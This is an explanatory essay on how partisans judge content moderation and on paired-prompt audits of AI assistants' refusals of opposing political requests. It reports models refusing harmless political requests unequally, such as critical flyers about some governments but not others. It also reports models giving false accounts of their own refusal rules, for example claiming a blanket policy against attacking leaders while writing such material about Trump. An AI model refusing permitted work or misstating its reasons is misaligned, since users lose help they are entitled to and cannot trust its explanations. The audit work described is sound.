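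That conclusion is narrower than some of the headlines. The study shows that an unbiased policy could have produced the gap, which weakens any argument based on the gap alone, but it does not show that Twitter's policy was unbiased. Twitter could have suspended people for many reasons besides the news sites they linked to, and a company might apply a rule unfairly to a group that also breaks it more often.

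### Who decides what is false

A reader who accepts the numbers may still object that somebody had to decide which news sites were low-quality. If the judges lean left, a rule against misinformation is in effect a rule against the right. Reason, a libertarian magazine, anticipated a complaint about the word "misinformation" right after describing the *Nature* study.

Democrats and Republicans disagree strongly about what is false. In Cato's survey, 79 percent of Democrats but only 8 percent of Republicans said it was "definitely false" that the 2020 election was stolen. Republicans were more likely to reject some claims more common on the left. Sixty-four percent of Republicans, compared with 31 percent of Democrats, said it was definitely false that the world will end in 12 years if people do nothing about climate change. Large majorities of both parties, 93 and 92 percent, rejected drinking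 bleach as a treatment for Covid-19.

In the worked example, this disagreement can make a uniform policy look severely biased. Suppose side A regards half of its 100 "violations" as legitimate opinion. It then counts 950 legitimate posts, of which the moderators removed 54 (45 of the disputed posts and the 9 ordinary mistakes). Side A therefore lost 5.7 percent of its legitimate posts, while side B lost only 1 percent. Side A correctly calculates that, by its own definition, its legitimate posts are removed at nearly six times side B's rate. Better data on removals would not settle this argument, because the two sides disagree about what the rule should cover.

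Mosleh and colleagues tried to address the objection that the raters had a liberal bias by having politically balanced groups, and also Republican-only groups, rate the news sites. Trump supporters still shared more links to sites that these groups called untrustworthy. Liberal bias among the raters can't easily explain that result, although a site's overall rating is weak evidence of whether a particular article was false.

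Another test used judgements from a platform's users instead of experts. X's Community Notes programme lets users propose notes on misleading posts and relies on agreement among people with diverse views. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that the programme flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. They found no meaningful overrepresentation of Republicans among X's users that could explain the difference. The volunteers choose which posts to examine, so the ratio may partly reflect those choices.

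Politicians show a similar difference. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* checked its results against a second list of untrustworthy sites, compiled independently of the rating company NewsGuard. By that list, the share of Republican politicians' links that went to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9 percent in 2016–2018 to 11.3 percent in 2020–2022. For Democrats it stayed below 1 percent.

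However, the direction of the gap depends on which rule a platform enforces. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, studied how more than 13 million Twitter users shared almost 1.3 million messages from members of Congress between 2009 and 2019. The messages that liberals shared scored as more toxic on a standard automated test than those conservatives shared. A platform that cracked down on toxic language and ignored false news might therefore penalise more liberals even if it enforced its rules consistently, so a company can favour one side through its choice of rules alone.

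Some moderators do show political bias. ScienceUpFirst's *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* summarises a study that found political bias in which comments Reddit moderators removed. This does not contradict the YouTube result, because most Reddit discussion groups are run by volunteers with their own communities rather than by company staff following a central rulebook. But it does make "platforms are unbiased" too broad a conclusion. The YouTube and Twitter studies show that unequal totals are poor evidence of bias, not that bias is absent.

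### From removals to refusals

When a platform removes a post, it silences something the user has already written. If an assistant declines to write the tax essay, the user can still write it, or get it from another assistant, and publish it anywhere. People may therefore resent a refusal less than a removal, especially if they object to moderation on free speech grounds. In Cato's survey, 82 percent of Republicans wanted platforms to use the First Amendment, which protects speech from the government, as their standard. That standard is harder to apply when a user is asking someone else to do the writing.

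In another respect, a refusal may be more galling than platform moderation. A platform can usually point to a rule that the post supposedly broke, but a person whose harmless request is refused has broken no sensible rule and may feel accused of something.

The best defence of the platforms is that unequal removals can result from unequal rule-breaking. This defence works less well for assistants, because an essay for a tax cut is as harmless as an essay against it. If an assistant repeatedly refuses one and writes the other, its users' conduct can't explain the difference. Refusals are also easier to study than removals, because researchers can test an assistant with paired prompts. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, had to use the comments they found and adjust for the differences between them.

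The arithmetic of the worked example also applies in everyday use. If supporters of one party more often ask for help with, say, a false story about a candidate's criminal record, an even-handed assistant will refuse them more often in total, and they will have more refusals to complain about. A company that counted its refusals by party and found a gap could not tell from that gap alone whether it was being fair, just as no one could judge YouTube's fairness from the raw figures alone.

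Social media moderation differs from an assistant's refusals in two ways. First, platforms act partly on complaints from other users, and in Cato's survey strong liberals were far more likely than strong conservatives to have reported someone (65 percent compared with 24 percent). Moderators who applied the same standard to every reported post might still remove more conservative posts because they saw more of them. Other users don't see private requests to an assistant, so they can't report them. Second, other people often learn about removals and suspensions, unlike most refusals. In Cato's survey, 28 percent of respondents knew someone who had lost an account at least temporarily.

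Suspicion of technology companies probably carries over to AI systems more easily than the feeling of having been silenced. A Republican who thinks that major technology companies favour liberals has little reason to make an exception for Google's assistant, though they may have no opinion about a company such as Anthropic, which has never run a social network. Democrats' suspicions could carry over too. The share of Democrats who think technology companies favour conservatives rose from 16 percent in 2018 to 25 percent in 2024, before Meta changed its rules. These surveys don't measure how much such beliefs affect a person's judgement of a particular decision. Researchers can learn that only from experiments that vary the decision.

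## Experiments on how partisans judge moderation decisions

In an experiment, researchers can show many people the same moderation decision and randomly vary one feature of it, such as who made it. At least three things could affect how people judge the decision: whether they agree with the outcome, trust whoever made it, and get a good explanation. On real platforms, all three occur together, so a Republican who is angry that Facebook removed a post may think the post should have stayed up, distrust Facebook's staff, or resent getting no explanation.

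Most experiments that compare the parties ask people what a platform should do with a particular post.

### Headlines that both sides know are false

The parties may disagree about removing misinformation only because they disagree about what is false. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, tried to rule out that explanation. In the summer of 2021, they showed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans two political headlines each and told them that outside fact-checkers had found both false. One headline suited the participant's party and the other suited the opposing party. For instance, a headline that suited Republicans claimed that Joe Biden had broken his own mask mandate hours after signing it.

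The table shows the percentage of each party that agreed with three statements, averaged over both kinds of headline.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69 | 34 |
| I would report it as harmful | 49 | 27 |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29 | 65 |

Appel and colleagues wanted to know how much of this came from favouring one's own side, which they call party promotion, and how much from a general difference in attitudes to removal, which they call the preference gap. Their model for the chance that a participant wants a headline removed comes down to this:

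*P(remove) = γ + β × (1 if the headline suits the participant's party, 0 if it doesn't)*

For Democrats, γ was 0.75 and β was -0.11, so they wanted to remove 75 percent of the headlines that suited Republicans and 64 percent of those that suited Democrats. This 11-point difference is party promotion. Republicans showed none, with a γ of 0.34 and a β of about zero, so they wanted to remove about 34 percent of headlines whichever side they suited. The preference gap, which is the difference between the two values of γ, was 41 points. On the censorship question, neither party's answers depended on which side the headline suited.

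Participants were told that the headlines were false, but they still rated a fifth of them as accurate, and members of both parties were more likely to believe headlines that suited their own side. So the researchers repeated the analysis using only the participants who agreed that a headline was inaccurate, and then using only eight headlines that both parties rated as inaccurate to a similar degree. Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want the headlines removed. Beliefs about accuracy explained about 62 percent of the Democrats' leniency towards headlines from their own side, but very little of the gap between the parties.

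Most Republicans objected to removal itself, so they would still accuse a platform of censorship if it removed false headlines from both sides with perfect consistency, even when the removed headline had hurt a Republican. That attitude may not last, since Appel and colleagues cite research from about fifteen years earlier in which Democrats defended free speech more strongly.

### Harm, repetition and the owner of the account

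*Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) varied many more features at once. Its 2,564 American participants acted as moderators in late 2021 and judged 16 invented cases each. In every case, an account had spread misinformation about an election, vaccines, the Holocaust or climate change. The researchers randomly varied who owned the account, the owner's party, the number of followers, whether the owner had spread misinformation before and how much harm followed. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature changes the chance of removal, averaged over the others.

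The topic had the largest effect on removal decisions. Participants were 13 percentage points more likely to remove Holocaust denial than climate change denial. Severe harm, such as deaths, raised the chance of removal by 9 points compared with no harm, and a repeated offence raised it by 4. Severe harm and repetition raised the chance of account suspension by much more, 19 and 17 points respectively.

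The party of the account's owner made little difference. Democrats were no harsher towards Republican accounts than towards Democratic ones, and the same was true of Republicans in reverse. (Independents were an odd exception, because they suspended Democrats' accounts somewhat more often.)

Democrats nevertheless usually chose to remove the posts, whatever the topic, while most Republicans did so only for Holocaust denial. Republicans with accurate beliefs about the facts intervened more than other Republicans, but still less than Democrats. Differences in values may explain part of the gap. When Kozyreva and colleagues made participants choose between protecting freedom of expression and stopping disinformation, 64 percent of Republicans chose freedom of expression and 66 percent of Democrats chose stopping disinformation.

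### Insults and threats

Arguments about misinformation are partly about what is true, which is less of an issue with abuse. In *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024) showed 5,130 Americans a post about one of three targets: LGBTQ people, billionaires, or a truck driver with Christian bumper stickers. Some participants saw a post that criticised the target without abuse, while others saw an uncivil post, an intolerant post that sought to exclude the target, or a threat of violence. Participants then chose what the platform should do, from nothing to suspending the account.

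Incivility and intolerance each raised support for some kind of action by about 19 percentage points compared with the criticism, and a threat raised it by 42 points. The target also mattered. Across the abusive posts, 58 percent of participants wanted action when the target was LGBTQ people, 36 percent when it was the Christian driver and 21 percent when it was billionaires.

The next table shows how many percentage points more likely Democrats were than Republicans to want action.

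| Type of post | About LGBTQ people | About the Christian driver |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism without abuse | 21 | about 0 |
| Uncivil | 25 | 21 |
| Intolerant | 45 | about 0 |
| Threatening | 36 | 15 |

Democrats were more willing than Republicans to act even on insults and threats against a religious driver, whom the researchers had chosen as someone Republicans would identify with, so Democrats were not just protecting groups they sympathise with. But the top row shows a party gap over a post that abused nobody. The post said that Hollywood should stop pushing stories about gay couples, which is an ordinary if contentious opinion. It is the closest thing in these experiments to a harmless political request.

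In a second study, with 3,734 participants, the target was a Democrat or a Republican. Participants did not demand much more protection for members of their own party. Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to want action overall, and about 6 points more likely even when the target was a Republican. Both studies used an online panel that overrepresented Democrats, so the totals probably overstate the public's demand for moderation. Pradel and colleagues repeated the LGBTQ experiment with 1,200 people two weeks after Musk bought Twitter and reached the same conclusions.

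Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, showed 2,622 Germans and Americans a total of 20,976 invented posts and did find signs that partisans went easier on their own side. The type and severity of the message still mattered most, as in the other experiments. Together, these studies suggest that such favouritism exists but is usually small compared with the effect of the post's content.

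People may also overestimate how much the parties disagree. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Illusory interparty disagreement* that partisans agree on which hate speech to censor but don't know it. Someone who wrongly thinks the other party would have decided differently could see partisan influence in a decision both parties would have made.

### Who makes the decision

To study trust in the decider, researchers have to keep the outcome the same and change who is responsible for it. Pan and colleagues did this with 93 American Facebook users, of whom 35 percent were liberal, 31 percent conservative and 31 percent independent. Each participant judged four decisions about real Facebook posts, which the researchers had picked because people disagreed strongly about whether to remove them. The researchers randomly varied whether Facebook had supposedly removed the post or left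 it up, and who had supposedly decided: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of ordinary users.

Participants then rated five aspects of the process, including whether it was trustworthy and whether it could be fair and impartial. The researchers added these ratings into a legitimacy score with a 20-point range. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. The other differences, including the one between algorithms and contractors, were too small to be sure of.

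When participants compared all four processes directly, 51 percent chose the algorithm as the most impartial, and 46 percent chose the contractor as the least impartial. But 34 percent called the algorithm the least trustworthy, slightly more than the 30 percent who called it the most trustworthy. Many doubted that it could understand language and context. A quarter of participants thought contractors would carry out the platform's agenda, and 16 percent worried that the company could build its biases into an algorithm. So people may believe that a machine has no opinions of its own and still distrust its decisions.

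The results by party were inconclusive. Conservatives gave scores about 1.1 points lower than liberals did, but the margin of error was large enough to include no difference. With about 30 people in each political group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. One participant repeatedly complained that the platform had a liberal bias, and a few others assumed that experts would be liberal.

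*When AI moderates online content* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) compared human and AI moderation with a larger sample. The researchers told 676 people that AI, humans or both had decided whether to flag posts containing hate speech or suicidal thoughts. On average, participants trusted AI as much as humans, but their trust depended on whether the mention of AI made them think of machines as accurate or crude. Letting participants give feedback to the system increased their trust, apparently because it gave them a sense of control.

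Conservatives were more likely than other participants to trust moderation by AI, according to Penn State's account of the research. Molina and Sundar suggested that this might reflect distrust of mainstream media and social media companies. If so, conservatives were probably comparing AI with staff they suspected were liberal.

Other comparisons of human and AI moderators have had mixed results. *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022) reports a two-day experiment on a simulated social network in which participants trusted decisions less when they came from AI than from other users. *SoK* (2022), a review of moderation research, describes one study in which people viewed algorithmic moderation more favourably than human moderation and another with the opposite result. The human moderators differed between these experiments, and people may prefer AI to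 a company's contractor but not to fellow users.

Outside an experiment, changing who or what moderates usually changes the decisions too. In a 2026 study described in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate ‘toxic’ online content*, Aviv Barnoy found that a platform's AI system, its professional moderators and its users applied different thresholds to the same comments. Decisions also vary between automated systems. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, ran nine automated classifiers on comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. About 17.5 percent of the comments were flagged as offensive by exactly one classifier, and only 0.03 percent by all nine. Switching classifiers could therefore change which comments a company removes, even if its rules stay the same.

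### What a reason adds

Much of the research on explanations comes from Reddit, where moderators sometimes post a public comment saying why they removed something. Jhaver and other researchers surveyed Reddit users whose posts had been removed. Those who had received an explanation, or had read the community's guidelines, were more likely to regard the removal as fair and to say they would post again. A separate study, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), linked explanations to what users did afterwards. The researchers used a sample of 32 million posts, according to a MetaFilter discussion of the research, and concluded that educating users can work better than punishing them.

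People who see an explanation given to someone else may also respond well. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) used 85.5 million posts from two large Reddit communities to compare users who had witnessed an explanation with similar users who had not. The witnesses later posted more. Explanations are therefore unlikely to drive onlookers away, but people may post more without thinking the moderators are fair.

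None of these studies assigned explanations at random. A community whose moderators explain removals may also have clearer rules and friendlier members, and a user who reads guidelines may be more inclined to accept them. The true effect of explanations could therefore be smaller than the correlation.

In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) followed users after 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025 and estimated how likely each user was to go quiet, keep breaking the rules, or carry on posting without further trouble. Detailed explanations were associated with less rule-breaking afterwards in routine cases, but could backfire in serious ones. The pattern is patchy, since only 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and circumstances they tested remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

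Removals by bots were followed by the most compliance and the fewest withdrawals. Removals by a shared account for the moderating team were followed by the most withdrawals, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that users find an anonymous institution off-putting. Nobody assigned cases to bots or people at random, and the data do not include anyone's politics.

Zhou and colleagues also cite Gonçalves and others, who found that pointing users to general community guidelines made a removal seem less fair, while a transparent explanation improved trust. A vague reference to "our policies" may therefore make a refusal seem less fair.

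### Comparing the three effects

Pan and colleagues' results show that the perceived legitimacy of Facebook's moderation decisions varied more with whether participants agreed with them than with who made them. Participants' agreement was measured on a five-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Each step towards agreement added about 1.9 points to the legitimacy score, and moving from one end to the other added about 7.4 of the 20 available points. The largest gap between two deciders, a panel of experts and an algorithm, was 1.8 points in the panel's favour, about the same as one step towards agreement.

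The researchers chose each outcome at random, so whether participants got the decision they wanted was largely luck. This makes it hard to explain the result by saying that trusting people are also more agreeable. One of the five ratings measured satisfaction with how the decision was handled, which would rise with agreement almost by definition, but the pattern was similar when the researchers analysed the five ratings separately.

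Expert panels were better regarded, but their advantage was about as large among people who agreed with the outcome as among those who disagreed. Theories of procedural fairness would predict a larger advantage among those who disagreed. However, the sample was small, and participants read only a short description of each process.

It is harder to tell how much explanations matter compared with the outcome and the decider. No experiment here varied all three together, and the Reddit studies measure fairness and later posting on scales that can't be compared with a legitimacy score. The explanation probably matters less than the outcome, because a reason seldom changes what a person wanted, but this is a guess.

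### From a removed post to a refused request

Participants in most of these experiments were bystanders who judged what should happen to a stranger's post and had nothing to lose from the decision. Pan and colleagues point out that a bystander's opinion of an outcome comes mainly from beliefs and community norms, whereas people in a court case, for example, have a personal interest in the result. A person who asks an assistant for an essay in favour of a tax cut is more like the person in court.

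Agreement with the outcome mattered most to Pan's participants, but it hardly varies among users who are refused an essay, since almost all of them wanted it. Any difference in how they react would have to come from weaker influences, such as how far they trust the company or what reason they were given. These could help explain why one user is unbothered by a refusal and another sees bias. Agreement would matter again if the user posted a screenshot, because strangers would judge the refusal partly by whether they wanted the essay to exist.

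Several findings concern the severity of a harmful post, repeated offences or the identity of the victim, which have no counterpart in a request for an essay about income tax. Democrats' greater support for removing misinformation was based on preventing harm, so it does not imply that they would tolerate the refusal of a harmless request. The party gap over the Hollywood post is a partial exception. It suggests that some Democrats might accept a refusal to write an argument against showing gay couples in films, even though the argument abuses nobody, and that Republicans would be less likely to accept it.

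Whether Republicans' dislike of removal extends to refusals may depend on the reason for it. If they are concerned about free speech, they might not mind refusals, since a refusal silences nobody. If they dislike companies deciding what people may read, they would also dislike refusals. *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (Urman, Hannak and Makhortykh, 2023) gives some support to the second possibility. It reports a survey of 398 Americans on how search engines should treat misleading or offensive results. Warning users about such results was the most popular option, and removing them was the least popular. More conservative respondents and those with less trust in search results were more likely to oppose moderation. Searching is closer to using an assistant than scrolling through a feed is, because the user has asked for something and the company decides whether to supply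 it. But the survey was not an experiment, and it did not cover harmless material.

The findings on explanations seem easier to apply to AI refusals, particularly those from users whose own posts had been removed. These users were directly affected, and getting an unexplained decision from somebody with power over them is much like getting a refusal with no reason given. But users can also learn from an explanation how to avoid another removal, a benefit that doesn't carry over to refusals of harmless requests.

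The findings on AI moderators may not apply to AI assistants at all. Conservatives who trusted AI moderation may have seen it as a way around the company's staff. An assistant does not offer this, because the company trained it and is responsible for what it writes. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, which is consistent with this explanation.

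These experiments also largely did not measure perceived slant. Appel, Kozyreva and Pradel and their colleagues asked what a platform should do with a post, and Pan and colleagues asked whether a process could be impartial, but none of the four asked participants which party a decision favoured. A person could apply the same standard to both sides, as most participants did, and still believe that Facebook does not. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) used a more suitable measure. Its 1,354 partisan participants rated notes attached to social media posts for helpfulness and, separately, on a nine-point scale from favouring Democrats to favouring Republicans. At least three Democrats and three Republicans rated each note. Asking both questions about a refusal would distinguish users who only found it unhelpful from those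 who thought it favoured one party.

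## Audits that compare refusals of opposing political requests

Whatever partisans believe about an assistant, an audit can establish whether there was any unequal treatment for them to notice.

### How a paired-prompts test works

The auditor starts with a request such as the tax essay and writes a second version that changes only the side it serves. If the tone also changed, an assistant might refuse the ruder version regardless of its politics. The auditor then sends each version, ideally several times, and starts a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. A person or another AI model labels every response as a refusal or as help, and may also compare the depth of the two answers. The auditor compares the labels within each pair, then adds up the results across all the pairs.

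An audit can only persuade people who accept its pairs of requests as fair, and writing fair pairs is often the hardest part. The tax essay has an obvious opposite, but many requests don't. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) matched 50 left-wing topics with right-wing ones, including socialism with capitalism, Islam with Christianity, and the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the far-right streamer Nick Fuentes. A reader who thinks one of the two streamers is far more extreme would see equal treatment of them as biased.

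### Why the average refusal rate misleads

Suppose an auditor sends 100 pairs of opposing political requests to each of three hypothetical systems. System X refuses eight left-wing requests and eight right-wing requests, all from different pairs. System Y refuses both requests in eight pairs. System Z refuses only eight requests, all of them right-wing.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing requests refused | 8 | 8 | 0 |
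| Right-wing requests refused | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average refusal rate | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Pairs with a one-sided refusal | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Net tilt against the right | 0 points | 0 points | 8 points |

A customer who wanted the fewest refusals would choose Z, the only assistant that treats one side worse overall. X favors neither side overall, but its users could publish 16 pairs of screenshots in which it refused one side and helped the other. Half of those pairs would anger conservatives and half liberals. Y refused as many requests as X, but its users could publish no such pairs.

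If *L* and *R* are the numbers of left-wing and right-wing requests refused, and *n* is the number of pairs, then:

*average refusal rate = (L + R) ÷ 2n*

*net tilt = (R − L) ÷ n*

The tilt can't be more than twice the average in either direction. Z reaches that limit because all its refusals fall on one side. Working out the number of one-sided refusals requires the results for each pair, since X and Y have the same average and tilt but differ in that number.

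Even pair-by-pair results can be partly due to chance. A system that refused 8 percent of requests at random would produce about 15 one-sided refusals in 100 pairs (2 × 0.08 × 0.92 × 100). X's 16 could therefore be chance, or X could consistently refuse the left on some topics and the right on others. The auditor would have to repeat the prompts to find out. Z's result is harder to attribute to chance. If each one-sided refusal were equally likely to hit either side, all eight would fall on the same side in only one test in 128. If there were only three one-sided refusals, all of them would fall on the same side in one test in four.

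In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 5,600 pairs of prompts about hypothetical breaches of international law, swapping the aggressor and the victim within each pair. GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, had the lowest bias score for countries in conflict or political tension. But it often refused both versions, and Abboud and colleagues attribute part of its low score to those refusals. In 3.8 percent of pairs, it refused one version but not the other. Two of the Qwen3.5 models from China rejected the scenario's premise, for instance as factually wrong, for one country but not the other in 22 and 14 percent of the pairs about countries in conflict or political tension.

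Abboud and colleagues also reworded the opening sentence while keeping the countries the same, and the responses still changed a good deal. Swapping the countries added a further 1.24 points of disparity on a 15-point scale for countries in conflict or tension, and 0.57 points for fictional or uncontested ones. An auditor who only swapped the countries would have mistaken some ordinary inconsistency for political bias.

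### The developers' own tests

Anthropic built its 1,350 pairs in November 2025 from 150 topics and nine types of task, including stories, jokes and questions about evidence. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the responses on even-handedness, refusals and acknowledgment of opposing perspectives. The even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Llama 4 also had the highest refusal rate, 9 percent, while Grok 4 refused almost nothing.

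The published refusal rates are averages over both sides, so they don't show whether a model resembles X, Y or Z. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 percent of requests, so its refusal rates for the two sides can't differ by more than six points, but the average doesn't show which side, if either, it refused more often. The figures for opposing perspectives have the same limitation. Claude Opus 4.1 included counterarguments in 46 percent of its responses, and that average would be the same whether they were spread evenly or appeared mostly in answers to conservatives.

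Anthropic acknowledges several other limits. The test mainly covers American politics and gives every topic equal weight, regardless of how much voters care about it. Each prompt gets one response, with no follow-up. The comparison between companies is also rough, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic found that a system prompt can noticeably change a model's even-handedness.

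In May 2026, Phan and colleagues ran newer models on Anthropic's public pairs, with GPT-5.5 as the grader.

| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% |

Gemini refused eight times as often as GPT-5.5 and was about as even-handed. DeepSeek refused slightly less than Gemini and was less even-handed. Refusals can't explain most of Grok's low score either. If the score is the share of pairs that passed, the grader marked about 47 of every 100 pairs as uneven. Grok refused 10 percent of requests, so at most 20 of those pairs could contain a refusal. In at least 27 pairs, Grok answered both sides and gave one of them a worse answer. The large drop from Grok 4's 96 percent may partly reflect differences between the two tests, which used different graders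 and possibly different settings.

A model can also become more balanced by helping everyone less. Phan and colleagues tested this with a second set of 1,000 paired requests, built from their 50 matched topics. When they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses in its own app, its score for consistent tone rose from 39 to 51 percent, but its helpfulness score fell from 64 to 52 percent. They also trained a small model to improve on both measures at once.

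OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation used roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five per topic: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal, and emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the responses from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Unjustified political refusals were one of the five measures it graded. OpenAI describes such refusals as rare but gives no separate figure for them. Across all five measures, strongly worded liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones.

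The range of slants lets OpenAI test how a model responds to angry users, which pairs of polite prompts can't do. But the five versions differ in more than political slant. In the charged liberal version on immigration, the user asks why the country pays for a racist military build-up at the border. In the charged conservative version, the user asks why the country doesn't use the military against an invasion. If a model refused only the conservative version, the reason might be the proposal to use force rather than the political slant.

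OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses are not about politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01 percent of all responses would be a tenth of the political ones. The estimate is evidence that bias is rare in ChatGPT's overall use, but it is weak evidence about the response somebody gets when asking for the tax essay.

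### Biden and Trump in 2024

An older audit did find a large difference between the sides. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) asked 18 models about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies on 45 topics, putting each question to each model ten times, for a total of 48,600 responses. The table shows the percentage of questions the models refused.

| Question | About Biden | About Trump |
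|---|---|---|
| Negative effects of his policies | 35.6 | 16.9 |
| Positive effects of his policies | 15.8 | 21.0 |
| What his policies are | 2.1 | 3.9 |

Counting refusals by candidate is misleading because a refusal to criticise a candidate protects him. Averaged over the three types of question, the models refused 17.8 percent of questions about Biden and 13.9 percent of questions about Trump, which makes them look more reluctant to help Biden's side. When the questions are grouped by whom an answer would help, the models refused about 28 percent of those that suited Trump's supporters (praise of Trump and criticism of Biden) and about 16 percent of those that suited Biden's. Potter and colleagues found a pattern in Biden's favour within every model, although its size varied.

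All these models are now obsolete, and the newer tests don't repeat the questions. But the low refusal rates in the newer tests make a 19-point gap unlikely on ordinary American political requests, at least for some models. The overall gap between the two sides can be at most twice the average refusal rate. In the May 2026 comparison, GPT-5.5 averaged 1 percent, so its gap could be at most two points, and Claude Opus 4.7's could be at most six. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 8 percent, so its average alone can't rule out a gap as large as 16 points. These limits apply to the whole set of pairs, and a model could still be very uneven on a single topic or type of request.

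### Flyers against governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compared countries instead of parties. The Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's moderation decisions, sent ten models requests about the leaders and governments of ten places. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

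The models refused 14 percent of requests for a critical protest flyer or satirical limerick about the permissive places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. The requests came from an internet address in Australia, where both kinds of criticism are legal. Taiwan was an exception among the permissive places, with the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, so laws in the places being criticized can't fully explain the refusals.

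The overall figures average over models that behaved very differently. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about permissive places and 30 percent of those about restrictive ones. GPT-5.2 refused 23 percent and 24 percent respectively, so it refused more often overall but was much more consistent across the two groups. Grok 4 Fast refused nothing in either group, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 percent of the requests about permissive places and 59 percent of those about restrictive ones.

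The gap disappeared when the Oversight Board asked for opinions, such as whether the user should support a government. The models refused 41 percent of these requests for both groups. The Board demanded a yes or no, and it counted a reply as a refusal if it presented both sides roughly equally without choosing. A test with a stricter definition of refusal would therefore count many of these replies as declining to take a side. When the models did give an opinion, however, they were less likely to say that there were good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, often because of the risk to the protester.

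The models' stated reasons are especially relevant to how users interpret a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president and said in one refusal that its rule covered any political figure in any country. Yet it wrote all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five flyers against Xi Jinping, saying it does not produce material attacking world leaders, but it also wrote all five against Trump. The Board found no sign that these general policies existed, and it warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of the cause.

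Phan and colleagues published a similar example from GPT-5.5. When asked to attack Islam, the model said it couldn't help with a blanket attack on any religion and offered a shorter critique of particular practices instead. When asked to attack Christianity, it produced a long list of harms.

An explanation can therefore make a refusal worse. If an assistant declined the tax essay and claimed that it never writes one-sided political material, a user who later saw it write the opposite essay would know that it had made a false claim as well as treated the two requests unequally.

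The Oversight Board's results don't show a lean towards either American party, since Democrats and Republicans might equally want a flyer against Xi. The results also come from the underlying models with the cloud providers' extra safety filters switched off, so people who use the companies' apps could see different refusal rates.

### Language, context and origin

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) reports that a model could answer or refuse the same political question depending on how much text came with it. Barmettler gave nine models the official booklets for 48 Swiss federal votes, in four languages and at three levels of detail, and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the votes when given a brief German summary, but only 13 percent when given the full text with the arguments on both sides. In Romansh, which about 60,000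 people speak regularly, it refused 54 percent.

More context did not always reduce refusals. With the two longer versions, Grok 4.20 refused 50 to 73 percent of the votes in French and 22 to 27 percent in German. It refused less than 9 percent in all other conditions.

The same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 8 percent of Anthropic's pairs. Barmettler asked for a vote and treated ambiguous or multi-paragraph replies as refusals, whereas most of Anthropic's pairs are requests for an essay, an analysis or a story. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 percent of Anthropic's pairs, but Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that it repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes.

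The quizzes asked seven chatbots to choose from fixed answers on subjects such as abortion and globalisation. If a chatbot declined, the researchers told it up to five times to choose one of the options. Most answered after one or two reminders, and only Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept declining. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous version, had usually answered. When one quiz asked for ratings of the Democratic and Republican parties out of 100, every chatbot gave both 50 or declined except Arya, from the conservative social network Gab, which gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. A second message would have turned most of the refusals that Brookings recorded into answers, so a test that sends each prompt once could overstate how often a persistent user gets no answer.

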